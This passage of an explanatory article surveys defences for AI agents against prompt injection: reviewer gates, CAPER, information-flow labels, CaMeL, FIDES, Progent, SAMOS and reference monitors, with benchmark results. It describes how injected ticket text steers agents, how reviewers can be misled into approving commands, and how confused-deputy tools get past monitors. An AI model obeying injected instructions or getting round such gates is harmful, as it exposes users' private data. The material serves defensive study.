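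Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, looked for attacks that the reviewer would miss by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that the reviewer missed. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the project it was protecting, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and another set that Anthropic hadn't seen. Anthropic points out that these attacks are harsher than ordinary use, so 7% isn't the rate to expect from day to day, but it is more informative than a rate of zero for a company worried about deliberate attackers.

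Researchers also demonstrated successful attacks on automatic reviewers, outside the Trajectory Labs set, in July and August 2026. Trębacz and colleagues had already reported that OpenAI's testers could sometimes mislead its reviewer into approving a command, and they don't expect such a reviewer to provide firm guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sound advice only if they see few enough prompts to read each one.

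### Judging a command by its effects

Like Wang's approval token, these reviewers all decide without observing what the command does. Wu, Chen and colleagues built CAPER, which checks a command's effects (*Shall We Approve?*, October 2026).

They give the example of a user who asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard command whose effects depend on a file in the project. It deletes only the old build files in one project, but deletes the source code and the project's history in another. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which it will do.

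CAPER runs the command first and decides afterwards:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off and holds back the output, so the agent doesn't see it yet.
3. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, and condenses this into a report of at most 8 kilobytes.
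4. A model compares the report with the user's task. If it allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it blocks the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, a user asked for a database update, and the command also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and CAPER blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

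The researchers used two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 ordinary development requests that can lead to harm, including 275 with injected instructions. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Gate | Harm in SABER | Harm from hidden tools | Safe twins blocked |
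|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode, in Claude Code | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER, in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER, in the researchers' harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because they share a harness, an agent (GLM-5.3-Flash) and a reviewing model (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna). The results show the value of observing effects, but they don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it, because neither model is Anthropic's.

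Further tests on the hidden-tool tasks support that explanation. Without the report, a reviewer that read the whole conversation allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, because it couldn't check which were safe. Adding the report lowered these rates to 7.8% and 1.0%. A reviewer that read only the command and the report did best, allowing harm in 1.0% of tasks and blocking no safe twins. This lends some support to Anthropic's decision to keep the agent's prose from its reviewer. However, the user never wanted the harm in these tasks, so the reviewer had little need to see the request.

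CAPER interfered with ordinary work in SABER, where the share of tasks completed without harm fell from 57.4% with no gate to 48.6% as the agent declined or paused more often. A typical decision took about three seconds, roughly the same as for a reviewer without the report.

Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who know CAPER is in use. A program can also behave differently the second time it runs. In its standard form, the reviewer reads shortened tool results, so some of a stranger's text can reach it. SABER's overall rate combines injected instructions with the agent's own mistakes and risky requests from users, so it doesn't measure how well CAPER works against injection alone.

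CAPER also covers only shell commands, and it can undo only what happens inside the container. Priya's email and refund tools act on outside services, where a trial run would send the real email or pay the real refund. A reviewer still has to decide on those calls before seeing their effects.

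## Can a system block calls by tracking where the instructions came from?

The harness can't determine the effects of Priya's email in advance, but it gave the model both Priya's request and the stranger's ticket, so it can record which text came from whom. It can keep that record outside the model, where the ticket can't change it. A gate could then refuse the email because a stranger may have caused it, without assessing how convincing the ticket is.

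Computer scientists have studied this approach, called *information-flow control*, since the 1970s. It is hard to apply to an agent because the language model mixes everything it reads, so the harness can't tell which text led to a particular call.

### How labels block the email

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, deal with this by assuming the worst. In the simplest version of their method, every call takes the label of the least trusted text the model has read:

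1. The harness labels Priya's request and the developer's instructions *trusted*. It labels data in a tool result *untrusted* if an outsider could have written it.
2. It keeps one label for the whole conversation, which becomes untrusted as soon as any untrusted data enters.
3. When the model proposes a call, the call takes the conversation's label.
4. The harness compares that label with the one the tool requires, and refuses the call if the label isn't trusted enough.
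5. If the call runs, its result takes the least trusted label among the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. The result then joins the conversation.

If T stands for trusted, U for untrusted and ⊔ for taking the less trusted of two labels, then

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

and a call proposed after messages m₁ to mₙ has the label

ℓ(call) = ℓ(m₁) ⊔ ℓ(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(mₙ)

A single untrusted message is therefore enough to make the call untrusted. Suppose the shop requires a trusted label for sending email, but not for reading a ticket or answering Priya:

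| What happens | Conversation's label | Label required | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya asks for a summary, and the model proposes reading the ticket | Trusted | None | The call runs |
| The ticket arrives, and the model proposes emailing the customer records | Untrusted | Trusted | The harness blocks the call |
| The model answers Priya with a summary | Untrusted | None | Priya gets her summary |

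The pass rate for that email is therefore zero.

Costa and colleagues add a confidentiality label that lists who may read each piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result. If Priya and her manager may read the customer records, and the whole shop may read the ticket, text based on both may go only to Priya and her manager. The label would also block an email to the stranger. On its own, though, it would let the stranger trigger an unwanted email to the manager, so it limits the damage from an injected instruction without preventing the call.

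These rules also block emails that Priya wants. If she asks the agent to summarize the ticket and email the summary to her manager, reading the ticket makes the conversation untrusted, and the harness blocks the email. Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure how label checks affect task completion by an agent based on GPT-4o. With the benchmark's four settings weighted equally, the agent completed an average of 84% of ordinary tasks without label checks and 42% with them. In the Slack setting, the rate fell from 93% to 20%.

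### Keeping the ticket away from the planner

An agent can do more under these rules if the model that chooses its calls never reads the untrusted text. Willison proposed such a design in 2023, now known as the dual-LLM or two-model pattern. A planner model chooses the tool calls, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. The harness stores the quarantined model's output under a name, and the planner uses that name without seeing the contents.

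With this design, Priya could have her summary emailed to the manager. The planner calls the ticket reader, and the harness stores the ticket as `ticket_1`. The planner then has the quarantined model summarize `ticket_1`, and the harness stores the result as `summary_1`. Finally, the planner proposes an email to the manager with `summary_1` as the message. The stranger's text never reaches the planner, so it can't change the recipient or add another email, though it might produce a false or empty summary.

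CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the planner write the whole job as a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. As Leong describes it, this separates the program's steps from the data they handle, so a ticket can't change which steps the agent runs. A custom Python interpreter runs the program and checks where the arguments came from before each tool call. This check matters when the program takes an argument from a ticket. If Priya asks the agent to reply to whatever address the customer gives, her program will include a step that emails an address a stranger can choose.

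Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, doesn't need a complete plan in advance. It labels each field of a tool result separately and hides only the fields that would make the conversation less trusted. Priya's planner could receive a ticket's number and arrival time, which the shop's own software generates, but only a placeholder name for the message. It could then choose its next step based on the visible fields.

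Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden message. It can open the message, but then the conversation becomes untrusted and the harness blocks any later call that requires a trusted label. Alternatively, it can send the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers, such as whether the customer wants a repair appointment. A "yes" from an untrusted ticket is still untrusted, but the shop could write a policy that accepts it, because one word can't contain an instruction to email customer records. The stranger can still cause a false "yes", so the shop should accept such answers only where a wrong one does little harm. Costa and colleagues left limited answers out of the version they tested on AgentDojo, because most of its tasks didn't need them.

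The formal guarantee for FIDES covers only direct flows of information. If the labels are right and every call goes through the check, the agent can't copy private data anywhere the policy forbids. An outsider might still learn something from which calls the agent makes. For example, if the agent books an engineer's visit only for machines with a certain fault, anyone who can see the bookings can infer what the customers reported. To prevent this, the harness would have to block nearly all calls with effects visible to outsiders once the agent had read anything private. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive to be practical.

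### Limiting permissions before the agent reads anything

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of events instead of labels. Before the agent reads any tickets, a model reads Priya's request and the list of tools, then writes a policy that allows only the calls the job seems to need. The policy can also restrict a tool's arguments, for example by letting the agent read one ticket but not others. Ordinary code checks every call and blocks any that the policy doesn't allow. The stranger can't influence this first policy, because the model that writes it hasn't read the ticket.

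Agents often discover partway through a job that they need another tool, so Progent lets the model revise the policy after a tool result arrives. By then, the stranger's text may influence the revision. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions implies another, to compare the policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and A(P′) is the set that the new one allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only if

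A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other revision needs approval. If the ticket misleads the model into adding email to Priya's policy, the solver detects the addition no matter how well the model justifies it.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *monotonic confinement*, meaning that the agent's permissions can shrink but never grow between approvals. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion in the team's AgentDojo tests, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of revisions needed approval. Having so few approval requests should help users pay attention, but monotonic confinement doesn't guarantee that the first policy is narrow enough or that the approver makes good decisions.

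Progent's best-known result doesn't depend on this guarantee. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0% in a test that automatically approved every policy expansion, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the policies. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user. The first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from deciding what the agent needed before it read anything hostile. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's revisions can loosen a policy when a tool result contains an attack. This remains possible whenever expansions are approved without careful review.

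Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, restricts what an agent can do in one session, without using labels or generated policies. The agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision. Priya's agent has all three, because it reads strangers' tickets, receives customer records and sends email. The shop could follow the rule by removing the records from the ticket reader's results, or by having a person approve every email.

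A developer needs only a list of tools to apply this rule, so it is a good check to run before building anything, but it is only a rough guide. An agent that reads tickets and edits the shop's public help pages, with no access to private data, satisfies the rule, but a stranger could still get it to replace the shop's phone number with their own.

### Labels on MCP tools

An organization that uses many MCP servers may not be able to change the agent or label every field those servers return. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis, proposes SAMOS, a simpler system that labels tools instead of data. A developer or administrator marks the information each tool reads, and the places it writes to, as high or low confidentiality. All the agent's MCP calls pass through a gateway, which keeps a label for the session and blocks calls that would break the policy.

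Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub's MCP server. Reading the public issue gives the session a low label. When the injected instruction leads the agent to request a private repository, the gateway blocks the request because a session with a low label is trying to read highly confidential data. The private data never reaches the model, so the agent can't publish it.

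A label on a tool is less precise than a label on data. GitHub's file reader can open both public and private repositories, so neither a "high" nor a "low" label is always right. Ntousakis suggests either changing the tool to report how confidential each file is or splitting it into two tools. Priya's ticket reader would be harder to label because a single result contains both a stranger's message and private customer records. Like Invariant Labs' one-repository rule, the GitHub policy would block some legitimate work across repositories. The thesis contains one worked case and no benchmark, so there are no figures for how many attacks SAMOS would stop or how much legitimate work it would block.

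### How the designs performed on AgentDojo

AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks cover banking, travel, Slack and office work. The table gives each design's results with its protection on, and compares its task completion with that of an unprotected agent. Willison's proposal predates the benchmark, so the first row uses the closest design that Costa and colleagues tested, which hides tool results from the planner but has no quarantined model to read them.

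| Design | Attacks | Tasks completed, unprotected → protected | What the design guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden results, without a quarantined model | None succeeded, against 152 with no protection (Costa and colleagues) | 84% → 46% (Costa and colleagues) | Untrusted text can't influence the choice of calls |
| CaMeL | The gate would allow 16 of 609 (*Ajar*) | 87% → 65% (*Ajar*) | Untrusted text can't change the program's steps |
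| FIDES | None succeeded, against 152 with no protection (Costa and colleagues) | 84% → 50% (Costa and colleagues) | Calls that violate the label policy don't run |
| Progent | Success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% (Shi and colleagues) | 88% → 88% (*Ajar*) | Permissions can't grow without approval |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems because the studies used different models and measured attacks differently. The figures for hidden results and FIDES come from GPT-4o, while the completion rates for CaMeL and Progent come from newer Claude models. A better planner makes better use of hidden data. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 41% with GPT-4o.

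Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent subject to the same label checks. This shows that hiding data selectively works better than letting one ticket make the whole conversation untrusted. However, a company that currently uses no label checks would care more about the fall from 84% to 50%.

The count of zero successful attacks against FIDES means that no attack violated the policy, although an attacker might still have got the agent to send a harmless message. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks, which Costa and colleagues reclassified after inspecting the runs. Across the designs they tested, the reclassified attacks included calls that the policy had blocked but AgentDojo had counted as successful, attacks that changed only the text of an answer, and calls that the policy permitted, such as a Slack message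 with no link and no confidential content.

The researchers also had an advantage that Priya's shop wouldn't have. They labeled fields untrusted based on which ones AgentDojo's attacks target. This is a reasonable way to test whether the checks work when the labels are right, but it can't measure how often an engineer would label a field trusted when a stranger can write to it.

### When the next step has to come from outside

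Some jobs require the agent to act on what an outsider has written. Costa and colleagues put about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks in this category, and more than 40% of those in banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES usually failed these because reading the file made the conversation untrusted, so the harness refused the payment. Costa and colleagues regard these failures as the policy working as intended.

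In one banking task that *Ajar* examines in detail, the agent must read a landlord's notice and update the user's standing rent payment. The notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200. The new amount is in the notice, which an attacker can write to, but not in the user's request. When the researchers submitted the correct update to each system, CaMeL refused it and Progent allowed it. But Progent's policy didn't restrict the amount, so it also allowed the agent to set the rent to 12,000, 0.01 or nothing.

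The label on the notice already correctly shows that an outsider wrote it, so better labels wouldn't solve this. The harness also needs information about whether this outsider may change the payment amount. The user could provide that in the request, perhaps with a limit of 1,300, or confirm the new amount before the payment changes. Without one of these, a system must either refuse an update the user wants or trust an amount that might be false.

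Labels are more useful against false data when a trustworthy copy exists. In the agent data injection example, a stranger's message imitated the ticket system's address field. If the harness labels the real field trusted and hides the message, the planner can pass the real address to the email tool without reading the imitation. This works only if the harness separates the fields before any model reads them, and it doesn't help a customer who has moved and gives the new address in the message. Strict tracking can also reduce task completion, as it did in Choi and colleagues' tests.

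Progent also doesn't stop outside text from influencing which call the agent chooses when the policy allows several. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from a list of valid options. They exclude such attacks from what Progent tries to prevent, along with attacks that change only what the agent tells the user. If Priya's ticket contained false claims about a competitor's coffee machines, Progent would not keep them out of her summary.

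### Who writes the labels and policies?

Every guarantee above holds only if someone has described the shop's data or the agent's job correctly. FIDES requires a developer to wrap each tool in code that labels its results. A developer might label whole order records as trusted because the shop runs the database, but customers type the delivery notes. A customer could then write instructions in the notes, and the harness would treat them like the shop's own data.

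FIDES can represent this more precisely by recording everyone who might have written each field. When the agent combines two fields, the list for the result includes the writers of both. But someone still has to work out who can write to each field, and revise the labels when, for example, the shop adds a customer comment box to its order form. SAMOS takes less work because each tool needs only a few marks, but it is much less precise. Its gateway also relies on those marks being accurate, so an administrator should check them before connecting a server from an unfamiliar developer.

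Progent shifts most of this work to a model, which writes a new policy for each request. This saves the operator from writing ScopeGate-style rules for every job, but the model can make a rule too loose, as it did with the rent, or too tight. An organization can also add fixed rules that override the model's. A shop could use these to prohibit all email to outside addresses. In ASB, another benchmark of injected instructions, generated policies reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, while rules written by people blocked every attack. Most of the attacks that still succeeded with generated policies involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions made them look relevant to the user's task.

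### How much unneeded privilege do defenses leave open?

If the model ignores a malicious ticket, an attack success rate can't show whether the gate would have stopped the email. *Ajar*, a September 2026 study, measures the gate separately by determining how it would handle calls the agent never made.

The researchers used AgentDojo's tasks and reference solutions to generate 3,551 different calls, some of which a task needed and most of which it didn't. They offered these calls to five defenses, many of them at several points in a task. Each unneeded call c has a weight w(c) of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether its effects can be undone and whether they reach other people or money. A defense's score is

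leakage = (total weight of the unneeded calls it allows) / (total weight of all the unneeded calls)

The study also measures how many necessary calls each defense allows, because a defense that blocked everything would score zero but be useless. The table includes two other systems: AC4A, in which a model writes one access policy for each task, and Permission Assistant, in which a model judges each call against the user's request. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies or made the decisions for all five systems.

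| Gate | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the tools each task needs | 35.5% | 100% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | – | 92.4% → 89.0% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
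| A list of exact calls, from the reference solutions | 0.2% | 91% | – |

The first row shows that capability gating alone, even with a perfect list of tools, leaves more than a third of the weighted, unneeded privilege open. The last row shows that a gate can be far tighter than any of the five without blocking most needed calls, though it isn't a practical defense because the researchers wrote it using the answers.

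Lower leakage doesn't have to mean fewer completed tasks. Progent's leakage was less than one percentage point below AC4A's, but its agents completed 37 percentage points more of their tasks. CaMeL's leakage is low partly because it blocked 41.5% of the calls that a task could legitimately make in some workable order, compared with 22.7% for Progent and 8.8% for Permission Assistant. Blocking a single call can make a whole task fail if later steps depend on that call.

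Revising its policy during a task reduced Progent's leakage. When the researchers froze the first policy, leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of needed calls it allowed changed little. But the revisions also made Progent inconsistent. In 16 cases, it allowed a legitimate call and later refused the same call in the same task because the policy had narrowed.

Auto mode scores high partly because it has a different purpose. Anthropic's reviewer looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, not for every call the task doesn't need. It refused at most 2.5% of legitimate calls on a smaller shared set, where the other four refused between 5% and 32%. But the gap also matters for security, because auto mode would have allowed every call needed for 74 of 581 attacks, or about 13%, compared with 3% for CaMeL and 6% for Progent. For those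 attacks, the user would have to rely on the model ignoring the injected instruction.

The differences among the other four are too small to rank them by leakage. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, and AC4A's score ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% when the researchers repeated the test with identical inputs. About 73% of the judgments about whether a task needed a call relied on the researchers' own rules, because AgentDojo's built-in checks could confirm only the others. The study also doesn't measure successful attacks. The benchmark's standard attack no longer worked on the team's unprotected agent, so the test couldn't show a tighter gate stopping an attack that a looser one let through.

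### When the source is genuine but the instruction isn't

A harness can reliably check a record's source and still carry out a stranger's request. Leong tested this in October 2026 with a *reference monitor*, a gate outside the model that every sensitive call has to pass. Each record that enters the agent's memory needs a valid signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. Each deletion needs a token, issued before the model starts work, that names the folder where the agent may delete files. The monitor compares the token with the file the call would affect.

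In 1,350 trials with three models, the agent never deleted a file outside the folder named in a token. The test was less demanding than that total suggests, because in 750 of the trials the monitor rejected a forged, altered, outdated, reused or unsigned record before any model read it. In the other 600, the models made 83 attempts to delete something outside a token's folder, and the monitor refused them all. A simpler check of only the file path's text would have allowed 34 of those attempts, because the path appeared to stay inside the folder but led elsewhere.

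Leong also tested a confused deputy, a legitimate tool that signs a record containing an attacker's request. When the request named a file inside the permitted folder, the agent deleted files in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor applied its policy correctly each time, because the signature was valid, the tool really had supplied the record, and the token covered the folder. For comparison, the agent carried out deletions the owner had approved in 120 of 150 trials. When Leong allowed one of the models to write longer responses, these figures rose to 36 of 42 and 144 of 150. The limit on response length had caused most of the failures to carry out approved deletions.

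Priya's ticket system is in the same position as that tool. It can correctly label a ticket as coming from the shop's own database, but a stranger wrote the message inside. The message would need its own label to show this. The shop would then have to decide what an untrusted message may trigger. In a separate test, Leong blocked sensitive actions based on the source label alone. This reduced attack success from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate request for a sensitive action from a user or a tool.

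Leong describes the reference-monitor trials as a test of whether the code works correctly, not as an estimate of how well it would resist an attacker who adapts to it. The monitor is a prototype by a single author, and nobody has independently repeated the work. The 31 deletions are still informative because they don't depend on any flaw in the code, so a better signature or a stricter path check would not have changed the result.

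### From research code to products

The results for CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and SAMOS all come from research software, not from mainstream products with these designs built in. Google's researchers have released CaMeL's code, and Microsoft's have released a tutorial for FIDES. Progent can work with popular frameworks. Shi and colleagues connected it to LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and the coding agent OpenHands, and the attack success rate fell to around 1% in each.

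Claude Code's auto mode uses part of the idea by hiding tool results from its reviewer, but it doesn't label the call that follows. If the outside address in Priya's email came from the ticket, the reviewer has to infer that from her request, whereas FIDES would have a record of it.

The designs also differ in how much of an existing agent a company would have to change. CaMeL replaces the ordinary agent loop with a planner and an interpreter. FIDES needs a new planner and labels for every data source. Progent and SAMOS can sit between the agent and its tools, which makes them easier to add, but there they can check only the calls that pass through them. Shi and colleagues point out that when Progent runs as a separate proxy, it can't protect tools built into the agent. A company that added such a proxy for its email and refund tools would still need another control if the agent had a built-in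 shell.
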